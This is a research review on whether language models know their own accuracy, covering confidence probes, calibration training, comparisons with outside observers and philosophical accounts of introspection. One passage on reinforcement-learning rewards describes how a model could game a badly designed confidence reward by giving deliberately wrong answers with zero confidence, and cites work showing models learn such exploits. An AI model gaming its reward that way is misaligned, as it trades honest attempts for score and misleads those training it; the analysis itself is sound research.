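A model could raise its change rate without anticipating its answer. It might choose at random, pick something implausible or become less predictable overall. Random choice would give chance accuracy on questions the model had previously got wrong, but all the models that changed more often did better than chance. A model that picked something implausible would seldom choose its earlier second choice. According to the earlier report, GPT-4.1 chose it in 57% of its changed answers on science questions and 71% on factual ones,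 compared with about 33% by chance. Less predictable behaviour would raise the entropy of the answers, which happened with Grok 3 and Qwen 3. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed all these checks on both sets of questions.

Even for these three, another possible explanation is that being told an answer was wrong disturbs the model more than being told it was lost. A disturbance would mostly change close decisions, usually switching the model to its second choice. It wouldn't necessarily raise the entropy if it consistently pushed the model towards another option. All the models were more likely to change answers they had been unsure of, which fits this explanation. A model that anticipated its answer should find confident answers the easiest to avoid, because they are the easiest to predict.

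The pattern of success also differed from that in the Delegate Game, so anticipating an answer and judging its chance of being right may be separate abilities. The Delegate Game tests more directly whether models act on their confidence.

### How far the second claim holds

Many language models act on something that varies with their uncertainty. This holds after controls for surface difficulty and, in Ackerman's decision-only control, even when the possible answers don't compete with the option to pass. These results support a modest form of the second claim. It is less clear that the models assess their confidence as a separate step, or that the steering experiment changed Gemma's confidence and not just its readiness to decline.

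The models also use the signal badly. In the Delegate Game, a model that passed on the right questions could make the team more accurate than either member alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this, raising accuracy by 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on the short-answer factual ones. In most cases the team did substantially worse than its better member alone.

These tests used models from 2024 and 2025. Current models may do better, since newer models did better than older ones in the Delegate Game. But better decisions would not necessarily show that a model had special knowledge of its errors. Kumaran and colleagues trained a probe to predict from Gemma's hidden states whether its answers were right. The information the probe added to the two confidence measures predicted abstention no better than chance (AUROC 0.51). Gemma's decisions to decline therefore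 showed no sign of using knowledge of its errors beyond what its confidence already contained.

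## What a model learns when trained to predict its own accuracy

Training a model on its own record of right and wrong answers might help it judge its answers better. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tried this at Anthropic with language models of up to 52 billion weights. The model answered each trivia question 30 times, and the share of right answers became the training target for that question, so 20 right answers gave a target of two thirds. The researchers added an extra output to the network and trained the whole model to predict this share from the question alone. They called the prediction P(IK), for the probability that "I know".

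The table shows how well P(IK) separated questions the largest model usually got right from the rest. The last column shows results after training on the first four tasks.

| Test questions | AUROC after training on trivia | AUROC after training on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Filling in a missing word | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
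| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The ability to rank questions partly transferred to new tasks, but calibration mostly didn't. P(IK) was well calibrated on trivia and usually too low elsewhere. On the missing-word task it was low for nearly every question.

P(IK) also changed with the contents of the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. On word problems, useful hints raised P(IK) and hints for a different problem lowered it. So P(IK) reflects more than which topics are hard, but it might still mostly measure how hard a question is for any model, as Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge. When they compared two models, each model's P(IK) was only 5 to 7 percentage points higher on questions that only it got right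 than on questions that only the other got right.

### Accuracy and output consistency

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated what a network uses to predict its own accuracy. They trained ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion weights, on multiple-choice questions about medicine, academic subjects and arithmetic. The models gave their confidence before answering and couldn't reason first.

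The researchers kept whole topics out of the training data. In medicine, they trained on 18 topics, including surgery and pathology, and tested on ophthalmology, physiology and skin. The arithmetic questions had nine levels of difficulty, and the held-out level was between levels used in training, so the arithmetic test was much closer to its training data than the medical test was.

They compared confidence with two quantities, both calculated from the probabilities p that the original model gave to the M options:

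accuracy = p(correct option)

output consistency = 1 − H(p) / log M

Consistency is 0 when every option has the same probability and 1 when one option has all the probability. It measures how often the model would repeat an answer, with no need to sample many answers.

Suppose the question is "What is 48213 × 87?" and the options are 4134231, 4194531, 4194831 and 4164531. The second is right, but a model gives 97% to the third, which differs from the right answer by one digit, and 1% to each of the others. Its accuracy is 0.01, the probability it gave the right answer. The entropy of the four probabilities is 0.24 bits out of a possible 2, so its consistency is 1 − 0.24/2, or 0.88. If the model had given 97% to the right answer and 1% to each of the others, its accuracy would have been 0.97 and its consistency still 0.88.

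Yax and colleagues added a small set of adjustable weights to each model and a linear probe at the end of the network, then trained both to minimize the squared difference between the probe's output and the model's accuracy. The adjusted network can no longer answer questions, so strictly speaking, a modified copy predicts the original model's accuracy.

### What trained confidence follows

Before training, the models' verbal confidence had an average correlation of 0.04 with accuracy on the held-out topics. After training, the probe's correlation was 0.73. But the researchers changed how they elicited confidence as well as the model, and some of the information may already have been in the hidden states before training. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained linear probes on hidden states recorded after a model had read a question but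 before it answered. These probes predicted success better than the model's stated prediction, including on factual questions unlike the trivia they were trained on.

The more surprising result is what the trained confidence followed. The table gives its correlations for one model, Qwen3.5-9B, on four-option questions.

| Test questions | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
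|---|---|---|
| Held-out medical topics | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Held-out arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On medicine, the network had learned to predict the model's consistency better than its accuracy. The same held on average across the ten models for both medicine and academic subjects, where the correlation with consistency was 0.12 higher than the correlation with accuracy. On arithmetic, the correlation with accuracy was higher by 0.27.

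Plotting confidence against accuracy for the medical questions gives a U shape. Confidence is high at the right, where the model is almost certain of the correct answer, and low in the middle, where it doesn't strongly favor any option. It is often high again at the left, where the model is almost certain of a wrong answer. Confidence never falls below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, even though the model's accuracy on many questions is close to 0.

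A calculation explains this shape. Suppose that on 1,000 medical questions the model gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each, and that its top option is right on 800 of them. Its average accuracy is 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 78%. If nothing in the network distinguishes the 800 from the 200, predicting 78% for all of them gives the smallest squared error. When the model splits its probability evenly, its accuracy is 25% whichever option is right, so the best prediction is 25%. Predicting less than 25% would require some sign that the model's top option is worse than a random choice.

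Following consistency is therefore a sensible strategy for a predictor that can't tell firm true beliefs from firm false ones. Yax and colleagues similarly explain that a model can learn falsehoods in its training text as firmly as truths, and may have no internal way to detect these errors. They also cite a 2021 study by Caziot and Mamassian, which found that people's confidence in judging images, too, follows self-consistency more closely than accuracy. But the predictor still gives 78% confidence to the 200 wrong answers in the example.

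### Familiar questions

Arithmetic seems to have been an exception because the networks had trained on very similar questions, not because of something about arithmetic itself. Yax and colleagues tested every trained network on every set of questions. When networks had trained on arithmetic, their predictions followed accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on medicine and academic subjects. When networks had trained on those other subjects, their predictions followed consistency everywhere, including on arithmetic.

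The researchers also used a language model to measure how much each of 38,581 test questions differed in meaning from the 100 nearest training questions. The more a question differed, the more closely confidence matched consistency rather than accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). But 24,000 of the test questions were arithmetic, so differences between subjects may explain part of this correlation.

The order in which the two signals appeared is better evidence. In every subject, the correlation with consistency peaked early in training. With more training on medicine and academic subjects, confidence came to follow accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but kept following consistency on held-out topics. The network had apparently memorized how the model did on particular questions. On arithmetic, confidence shifted to following accuracy almost immediately, on both training and test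 questions.

A probe on the final layer could easily pick up consistency from the answer probabilities, which that layer determines, so the researchers repeated the training with the probe halfway through the network. Qwen3.5-9B's confidence on medicine still followed consistency (0.88) more than accuracy (0.76), but on arithmetic, accuracy no longer had the advantage (0.86, compared with 0.88 for consistency). A network can therefore compute its consistency well before the last layer. This doesn't show that the original models did so, since the training also adjusted the earlier layers.

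Yax and colleagues call it "first-person" metacognition when a network's predictions track its consistency, because the network reads a property of its own state. They call it "third-person" when the predictions track its accuracy, because anyone could learn a model's strong subjects from its results. The first label seems generous, since outsiders can measure consistency too.

### Training stated confidence

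Other researchers train the confidence a model states in words, and some deliberately use consistency as the target. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, sampled several answers to each question and measured how many matched the most common one. They then looked up how often answers with that level of consistency were right, and trained the model to state that figure. On mathematical word problems, the AUROC of GPT-4.1-mini's confidence rose from 0.53 to 0.76 and its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.75 to 0.04. The gains were smaller in new domains such as medicine and law. This method directly teaches the shortcut of judging accuracy by consistency, because a wrong answer the model gives every time gets the same high target as a right answer it gives every time.

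*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) did something similar with the small model Gemma 3 4B and reached an AUROC of 0.774 on trivia. The AUROC fell to 0.501 when the researcher assigned the targets to the wrong questions, so the improvement came from the targets.

Reinforcement learning uses the correctness of the answer instead. The model produces complete replies, each reply earns a numerical reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Ordinarily a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so a lucky guess is worth as much as knowledge. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) rewarded the stated confidence in an answer the model had already given, using a logarithmic rule. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the answer and the confidence together. Their reward subtracts the squared gap used in the Brier score, with y for the outcome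 (1 or 0) and q for the stated confidence:

reward = y − (q − y)²

A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 with 90% confidence and −0.01 with 10%.

Under this reward, a calibrated answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p), which equals p². The likelier answer always earns more, so a model has no incentive to give a certainly wrong answer with 0% confidence. That would change if the confidence penalty counted double, making the expected reward 2p² − p. An honest attempt with a 30% chance of success would then earn −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can learn to exploit badly designed rewards in this way on practical sets of questions.

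Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from several paragraphs. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, their reward lowered the ECE of the model's stated confidence from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised its AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, with almost no loss of accuracy. On six other sets of questions, ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.21 and AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.68. But on the original task, the answer token probabilities of the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning already had an AUROC of 0.72, so the new reward mostly brought stated confidence up to the level of a signal the network produced without it.

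Later results are more mixed. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained the same model on mathematics with a reward that also depended on its confidence in its reasoning. On other subjects, ECE fell from 0.49 to 0.16, while AUROC rose only from 0.53 to 0.54. The model had become less overconfident but barely better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a lightly tuned attempt with a reward like that of Damani and colleagues. Average confidence stayed between 91 and 93% while accuracy varied from 69 to 81%. On programming tasks, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that trained models still gave the same few confidence values to right and wrong answers.

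*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains that reinforcement learning adjusts a model's tendency to state a given confidence in proportion to how often the model already states it. If a model states 20% confidence in only one reply out of a thousand, training can rarely reward that answer, even where it would be the best one. The three models in the study gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies.

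They therefore add a stage of ordinary training first. Its target is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the correctness of the particular answer. If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, its right answers get a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%. The added stage improved both calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried. An error that the model makes every time gets a target of 0%, which discourages confidence in consistent errors. The target that Yax and colleagues used did the same, but their networks still gave such errors high confidence on unfamiliar topics.

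### Would the usual tests reveal the shortcut?

ECE and AUROC pool all of a model's errors. Suppose two thirds of the errors are inconsistent, and confidence separates them from right answers with an AUROC of 0.9. The other third are consistent, and their AUROC is 0.5. The overall AUROC is 0.77, which looks respectable even though confidence doesn't separate the consistent errors from right answers at all. ECE can also miss this problem, since 78% confidence in the earlier medical example's 1,000 firm answers, of which 800 are right, is almost perfectly calibrated.

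Damani and colleagues also tested whether the model's confidence was coherent. They sampled several answers to a question and added up the average confidence for each distinct answer. If only one answer can be right, the total should be no more than 100%. After training, it was close to 100% on the original task but still too high on new ones. This test catches a model that is sure of several contradictory answers, but not one that gives the same wrong answer every time with 95% confidence, because the total is then 95%.

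A better test examines consistent errors separately. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sampled 15 answers to each question a model had got wrong. It called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. The table shows the AUROC of several signals for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions.

| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
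| Token probabilities | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on science questions | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on trivia | 0.91 | 0.73 |

Every signal did worse on self-consistent errors, and semantic entropy, which depends on variation between answers, did slightly worse than guessing. The problem may become more important as models get larger, because larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors on these questions but about as many self-consistent ones.

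The probes did clearly better than chance, though, so the hidden states contain some information about these errors. Adding a probe on a second model's hidden states improved performance further. The training labels also matter. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes trained on correctness could separate right answers from wrong ones, but probes trained to predict semantic entropy could not.

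This suggests that a network can sometimes detect errors it makes consistently. But the probes that Tan, Sun and colleagues tested on such errors had also been trained on sets in which every error was self-consistent, so consistency was no sign that an answer was right. In ordinary training for calibrated confidence, consistent answers are usually right, and a model can get most of the reward by predicting how consistent its answer will be. Such training may therefore not teach it to notice the errors it makes consistently.

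## Whether a model knows more about its errors than an outside observer

A probe can find signs of an error in a model's hidden states, but some of those signs may only reflect how hard the question is. The third of the five claims about self-awareness is that a model's confidence carries information an outside observer lacks. Testing this claim requires comparing the model with an outside observer.

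The outside observer can be another language model. Suppose a probe on Llama's hidden states, recorded as Llama reads each question, predicts with an AUROC of 0.80 whether Llama will answer correctly. Researchers then train a second probe to predict Llama's results from Gemma's hidden states on the same questions. If this probe also reaches 0.80, the signal reflects how hard the questions are and is not evidence of self-knowledge.

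If the probe on Gemma's hidden states scores only 0.70 at predicting Llama's errors, Llama's hidden states might contain information about those errors that an outside observer lacks. But they might also just represent the questions better. In that case, they should also predict Gemma's errors better than Gemma's own hidden states do, so a fair test has to compare both models' hidden states on both models' errors.

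### How good a self-report has to be

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) defines introspection by this kind of comparison. A process counts as introspection only if it reveals an AI system's internal states more reliably than any process that needs no more computation and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. Introspection doesn't have to be perfectly reliable.

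The condition on resources matters because someone with a copy of the network and enough time could measure any hidden state, and no self-report could reveal more than that. A model meets the standard if it can report, with little computation, something that an outsider could find only with a resource-intensive probe.

Song and colleagues were replying to Comsa and Shanahan, who had proposed a "lightweight" definition earlier that year, under which a model introspects if it accurately describes one of its internal states and that state helped cause the description. Song and colleagues object with an example. Suppose someone takes your temperature while you sleep and shows you the thermometer when you wake up. You read it and report that you have a fever. Your report is accurate and your fever helped cause it, but anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer just as well.

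### Reports of sampling temperature

Comsa and Shanahan's example involved sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a program picks a model's tokens. They asked Google's Gemini models to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from it whether their temperature was high or low. In one case the model appeared to judge correctly. Comsa and Shanahan counted this as introspection because the temperature had influenced the sentence, which had then influenced the model's report.

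Song and colleagues repeated the task with four newer models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash). They varied the temperature from 0 to 2 and asked for a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*), sometimes specifying that it should be factual or crazy. Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, even when the real setting was the opposite.

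They then compared each model's report about itself with the judgments of models that saw only the prompt and the finished sentence. They used only low temperatures (0.5 or less) and high ones (1.5 or more). The models did no better than guessing, and they were no more accurate about themselves than about each other.

This is a good reply to the elephant example, but temperature is an odd thing to test. A separate program applies the setting to the network's scores, so the network never receives it. At most, the network could detect, when processing its own sentence, that the program had picked tokens the network had scored as unlikely. That would be private information of a sort, since another model would have given those tokens different probabilities. But a model's failure to use it is weak evidence about whether the model has access to something its network does compute, such as how firmly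 it has stored a fact.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

In an earlier experiment with a more favourable result, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained other models on descriptions of that behaviour. According to *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026), the models predicted their own choices more accurately than the other models predicted them, but this advantage was often limited to simple settings and did not consistently extend to tasks unlike those used in training.

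Song and colleagues cite this as evidence of privileged access in larger models after extra training, but their own condition on computation makes the result harder to interpret. An outsider who can run the first model could give it the question and read its answer, which takes about as much computation as asking it for a prediction and is more reliable. The experiment does suggest that a model's weights contain information about its behaviour that another model can't easily learn from examples. The models in Ackerman's Second Chance Game had no such training, and they showed only limited signs of anticipating their own answers. A model that can predict its answer also may not know whether that answer is right.

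### An observer that sees only the question

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used a very weak outside observer to measure how well a model's errors can be predicted from the question alone. The observer was a sentence encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning. With only 22.7 million weights, it can recognize a question's topic but has very little factual knowledge. They trained one classifier on the encoder's output to predict which questions Llama-3-8B would get right, and another on Llama's own hidden states, recorded before it answered.

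The encoder could use several shortcuts. If Llama is good at science and bad at history, recognizing the topic is enough to make a decent prediction. Yes-or-no questions are easier to get right by luck. Some answer keys are incomplete. For example, one lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so other correct answers count as wrong. The researchers removed some of these shortcuts by dropping the yes-or-no questions or testing on topics that weren't in the training data. The table shows the AUROC before and after these changes.

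| Questions | Sentence encoder | Llama's hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, original version | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| HotpotQA, no yes-or-no questions | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Explain (long answers), new topics | 0.62 | 0.69 |

On the original version of ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the encoder's improvement over guessing was 84% as large as that of Llama's hidden states. On new topics, it was only 37% as large. So an AUROC of 0.89 can mostly reflect the questions, but Llama's hidden states still had a clear advantage after the researchers removed the shortcuts they knew about.

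The encoder is a weak observer, so Llama's remaining advantage over it includes general knowledge as well as anything private to Llama. For example, Llama may have learned that a certain novelist is obscure, but any other large model might have learned this too. Seo, Lee and Yeo are therefore too generous in attributing the remaining advantage to self-awareness.

### Language models as observers

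Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, used observers as capable as the model they were predicting. They trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers were correct on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional subjects. In one version the predictor was given only the question, and in the other it was also given the answer. The table shows the AUROC for each combination.

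| Predictor | Model that answered | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |

When the predictors saw the answers, Qwen judged much more accurately than Llama whether Llama's answers were correct. Xiao and colleagues explain that Qwen knows more of the correct answers. This version of the test is therefore weak evidence about private information, but it shows that an outsider can be the better judge. A model that has learned something false is likely to accept its own wrong answer as correct, whereas another model may not have learned the same error.

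The version with only the question is a better test, because knowing the correct answer helps less. Xiao and colleagues emphasize how often the predictions were right. For Llama's answers, Llama's own predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. These figures are weak evidence, because Llama answered about 78% of the questions correctly, so a predictor could do as well by always predicting that Llama would be correct.

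The AUROCs are more informative. Averaged over both models, they were 0.755 for a model's predictions about itself and 0.743 for its predictions about the other. In two pairs of smaller models, the average was also higher for predictions about themselves, by 0.005 and 0.009. With around 3,500 test questions, differences this small could easily be chance. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness, which is fair, though the results don't rule out a small amount.

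Training might have hidden an advantage the models had before, so the researchers also compared five smaller models without training them. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for all five. Its AUROC was between 0.819 and 0.844 for the other models' answers and 0.794 for its own.

A record of past performance helped more in predicting a model's errors than being that model did. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the results of eight models, including itself, and it then predicted its own correctness with an AUROC of 0.867. Trained on its own results alone, it reached 0.835. The first version had about eight times as many training examples, so the comparison isn't entirely even, but the extra examples came from other models. This suggests that much of what Qwen3-8B needed to learn about its own errors was true of language models in general.

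### Errors that resemble recall

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied what signal a model's hidden states contain. They gave Llama-3-8B and a Mistral model 12,293 factual sentences to complete, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". The right answer is Honolulu, but a model may say Chicago because it has often seen Obama and Chicago mentioned together. If the person is little known, the model may have no relevant information and just name a plausible city.

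To separate these two kinds of error, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, meaning the model had relied on something it had learned about the person. Otherwise they called it unassociated. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The table shows how well several signals separated each kind of error from Llama's correct answers.

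| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the name's hidden states | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views for the name | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The last row shows how well an outsider could predict errors without any access to the model. Wikipedia page views for a name predicted unassociated errors almost as well as Llama's hidden states did, so most of that signal is public. Page views were useless for predicting associated errors, which mostly concern famous people.

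Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned, not whether what it recalls is true. This fits the earlier finding that confidence often follows a model's consistency instead of its accuracy. It also limits how well a model can be trained to decline questions it would get wrong. Llama declined 82% of new questions that led to unassociated errors after training on errors of that kind, but only 33% when the training and test questions both involved associated errors.

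But 0.69 is well above chance, so the hidden states contain some information about associated errors. The sorting method also makes these errors look like correct answers, because it selects errors in which the model relied heavily on the name. The researchers acknowledge this and report that associated errors also resembled correct answers when the researchers interfered with other parts of the network. They didn't train a probe on another model's hidden states to predict Llama's errors, so we can't tell from this study whether the 0.69 reflects information unavailable to an outside observer.

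### Questions on which models disagree

Ashuach and colleagues argue that comparisons between models can hide privileged information, because models tend to get the same questions right. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two of mathematics problems (MATH and GSM1K). For each model, they trained linear probes on its own hidden states to predict whether it would answer correctly. They trained other probes to predict the same results from the hidden states of the other two models, and from those of a large embedding model, which represents the meaning of text but doesn't answer questions. All the probes used the hidden state at the end of the question, before any answer. The main measure was:

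advantage = AUROC of the model's own probe − AUROC of the best outside probe

On the full sets of questions, probes of a model's own hidden states had no general advantage over probes of another model's. Gemma's own probe did slightly better than the outside probes on factual questions, but Gemma's hidden states were usually also the best outside predictor of the other models' results, which suggests that Gemma represents questions better in general. In mathematics, no model had an advantage in predicting its own results.

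However, any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. If Gemma's hidden states revealed perfectly whether Gemma would be right, but contained nothing about Llama, a probe that used Gemma's result as its prediction for Llama would still be right on about 80% of the factual questions. Gemma's private information about itself therefore makes it look like a good observer of Llama, which can hide the advantage of any private information Llama has about itself.

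Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all the questions but tested them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong. They did not train on these questions alone because Llama is wrong on them whenever Gemma is right. A probe trained that way on Gemma's hidden states could learn to predict Llama's result by predicting Gemma's and reversing it, without any information about Llama.

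The table shows the advantage on factual questions, averaged over the tested layers. The figures come from a version of the analysis that adds a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, as an observer.

| Model | Questions | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | All | +0.017 | +0.018 | +0.021 |
| Gemma | Disagreements | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 |
| Llama | All | +0.002 | 0.000 | −0.012 |
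| Llama | Disagreements | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 |
| Qwen | All | −0.005 | −0.010 | −0.007 |
| Qwen | Disagreements | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 |

On the disagreements, probes of each model's own hidden states did better than outside probes on every factual set. All nine differences were statistically significant in the main analysis, which excluded Qwen-3-32B. The models' own hidden states had no such advantage in mathematics. The differences on MATH were between −0.004 and −0.011, and outside probes did better at most layers on GSM1K, though that set has only about 140 to 220 disagreements per pair of models.

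Ashuach and colleagues summarize the factual advantage as about 5%, which is easy to misread. It isn't a difference of 5 points in AUROC. It is the share of the distance between the best outside probe and a perfect score that the model's own probe covered:

share = (AUROC of own probe − AUROC of best outside probe) / (1 − AUROC of best outside probe)

For Gemma on TriviaQA, the advantage of 0.034 is 6.8% of the distance between the best outside probe's AUROC and a perfect 1.0. This implies that the outside probe scored about 0.50 and Gemma's own about 0.53. By the same calculation, the models' own probes scored between 0.50 and 0.57 across the nine cases. A model's hidden states therefore contain slightly more information about these errors than another model's do, but the average probe does little better than guessing. At the best layer, the advantage was larger, up to 0.081.

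Not retraining the probes also puts the outside probes at a disadvantage. Suppose Gemma has private information about its own results and Llama has none. A probe on Gemma's hidden states will learn from the full set that Llama is usually right when Gemma is, which will mislead it on the disagreements. Llama's own probe will then do better even though Llama has no private information. So an advantage for one model doesn't prove that it has private information. But this explanation requires at least one of the models to have private information, and the advantage appeared for all three.

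The difference between facts and mathematics makes sense because two models can easily differ in which facts their training data contained and which they retained, such as the date of a treaty, while a long calculation is hard for any model of similar ability. The results for different layers fit this explanation. On factual questions, the advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew from about layer 10 to 15 onward, where earlier research suggests that models retrieve facts.

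Much of the signal seems to be familiarity with the subject of the question. When Ashuach and colleagues gave each model only a list of the names and nouns in a question, its own probes kept 54% to 75% of their improvement over guessing on the factual sets. They note that their evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show that the models use this information.

These results support a narrow version of the third claim, limited to facts and to models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Qwen-3-32B had a similar advantage on TriviaQA and HotpotQA but none on Mintaka. No comparable test exists for the largest commercial models, whose hidden states outside researchers can't examine.

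### Knowing one's chances and knowing what one is

A model could predict its errors on individual questions and still know very little about itself, just as someone with amnesia can say whether they know the capital of Australia even if they can't remember their own name.

In quick experiments from December 2026, described in *LLMs don't know who they are* (2026), Variengien asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the system prompt that normally tells them. They identified their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their version or tier, such as Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. *Know Thyself?* (2025) had similarly found that models could generally identify their family but couldn't reliably recognize text they had generated. They attributed most texts to GPT or Claude, apparently because they associated good writing with those names.

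The models were also bad at estimating their abilities. When Variengien asked for their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates. But Fable 5.2 is one of the top two models on the index (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Variengien found that recent models generally underestimate themselves.

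Earlier tests on individual tasks found the opposite bias. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan and colleagues asked models whether they would succeed at particular tasks. All the models were overconfident, and several became more so as they worked through multi-step tasks. But most predicted better than chance which tasks they would complete. The two results are compatible because a model judging a task can draw on how it processes that task, whereas estimating a benchmark score requires general knowledge about the model.

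A model has few sources of general knowledge about its own abilities. The text about language models in its training data was mostly written before it existed and describes older, weaker models. Variengien suggests that this text shapes models' beliefs about themselves more than their own behaviour does, even after training on millions of difficult tasks. When Variengien let models search the web and write code to test their abilities, the models barely changed their estimates. Most of the changes came from models working out when their training data ended and assuming they were released after that date. An outside observer could have made the same inference.

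## Whether confidence signals amount to introspection

Gemma can reject some of its own wrong answers, and its token probabilities don't predict which ones. Whether that is introspection depends partly on what happens inside the network and partly on what the word means, which is unsettled even when it is applied to people. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) reports that some philosophers and psychologists think introspection is closely related to consciousness, while others think it is an elaborate illusion.

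### Three accounts of self-knowledge

Suppose someone asks how sure you are that the Treaty of Tordesillas dates from 1494, and you reply "fairly sure".

On a functional account, a system introspects if an internal state tracks how reliable its answer is, causes its reply and can guide what it does next, such as looking the answer up. The form of that state doesn't matter. Comșa and Shanahan's lightweight definition, from *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), is the most permissive version, but they still reject one of their two examples as introspection, in which a language model describes the process behind its "creative" writing. Song and colleagues also require the system to have an advantage over outside observers.

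A strong account requires an additional representation of the state itself. Singh and colleagues list several philosophers who hold such views. David Armstrong and William Lycan describe an inner sense that scans other mental states, David Rosenthal describes a thought about the state, and Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich propose a dedicated monitoring mechanism. *Introspection in LLMs* adds that you must form the representation on the spot. If you only remember that you are moderately certain where a dish is, you aren't introspecting. By this standard, a model isn't introspecting either if it learned in training that it is bad at dates and repeats this when asked, even if it is right.

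On the philosopher Peter Carruthers's inferential account, people work out their own mental states with the same reasoning they apply to other people's. Alex Byrne describes a "transparent" procedure, in which you find out whether you believe something by considering whether it is true. To learn whether you believe that the treaty dates from 1494, you think about the treaty rather than about yourself.

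The best-known evidence for inference comes from a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who asked people to explain their own behaviour. *LLM introspection research is missing Nisbett and Wilson's* emphasizes the control that made the result striking, in which outside observers tried to guess the same explanations and did as well as the people themselves.

Suppose Gemma rereads "burrow" as the name for a hare's nest and judges it wrong. This is close to Byrne's procedure, and it also satisfies a functional account if the judgment affects what Gemma does next. Neither account requires Gemma to represent anything about itself. The dispute is therefore mainly about the strong account. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers they criticize define introspection functionally, but they object that a phrase like "introspective awareness" encourages readers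 to assume the stronger sense.

### Why privileged access isn't enough

Singh and colleagues agree that introspection in the strong sense requires privileged access. But they argue that this requirement alone is too easy to meet, because a language model computes everything from its hidden states. Any output that depends on those states in a way the prompt doesn't reveal would meet it.

A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the size of a hidden state passes a threshold. The rule has privileged access, because nobody can find out that size by reading the prompt. But whoever wrote the rule chose the words, and the same mechanism could print any other message. Nothing in the mechanism makes the signal about tampering.

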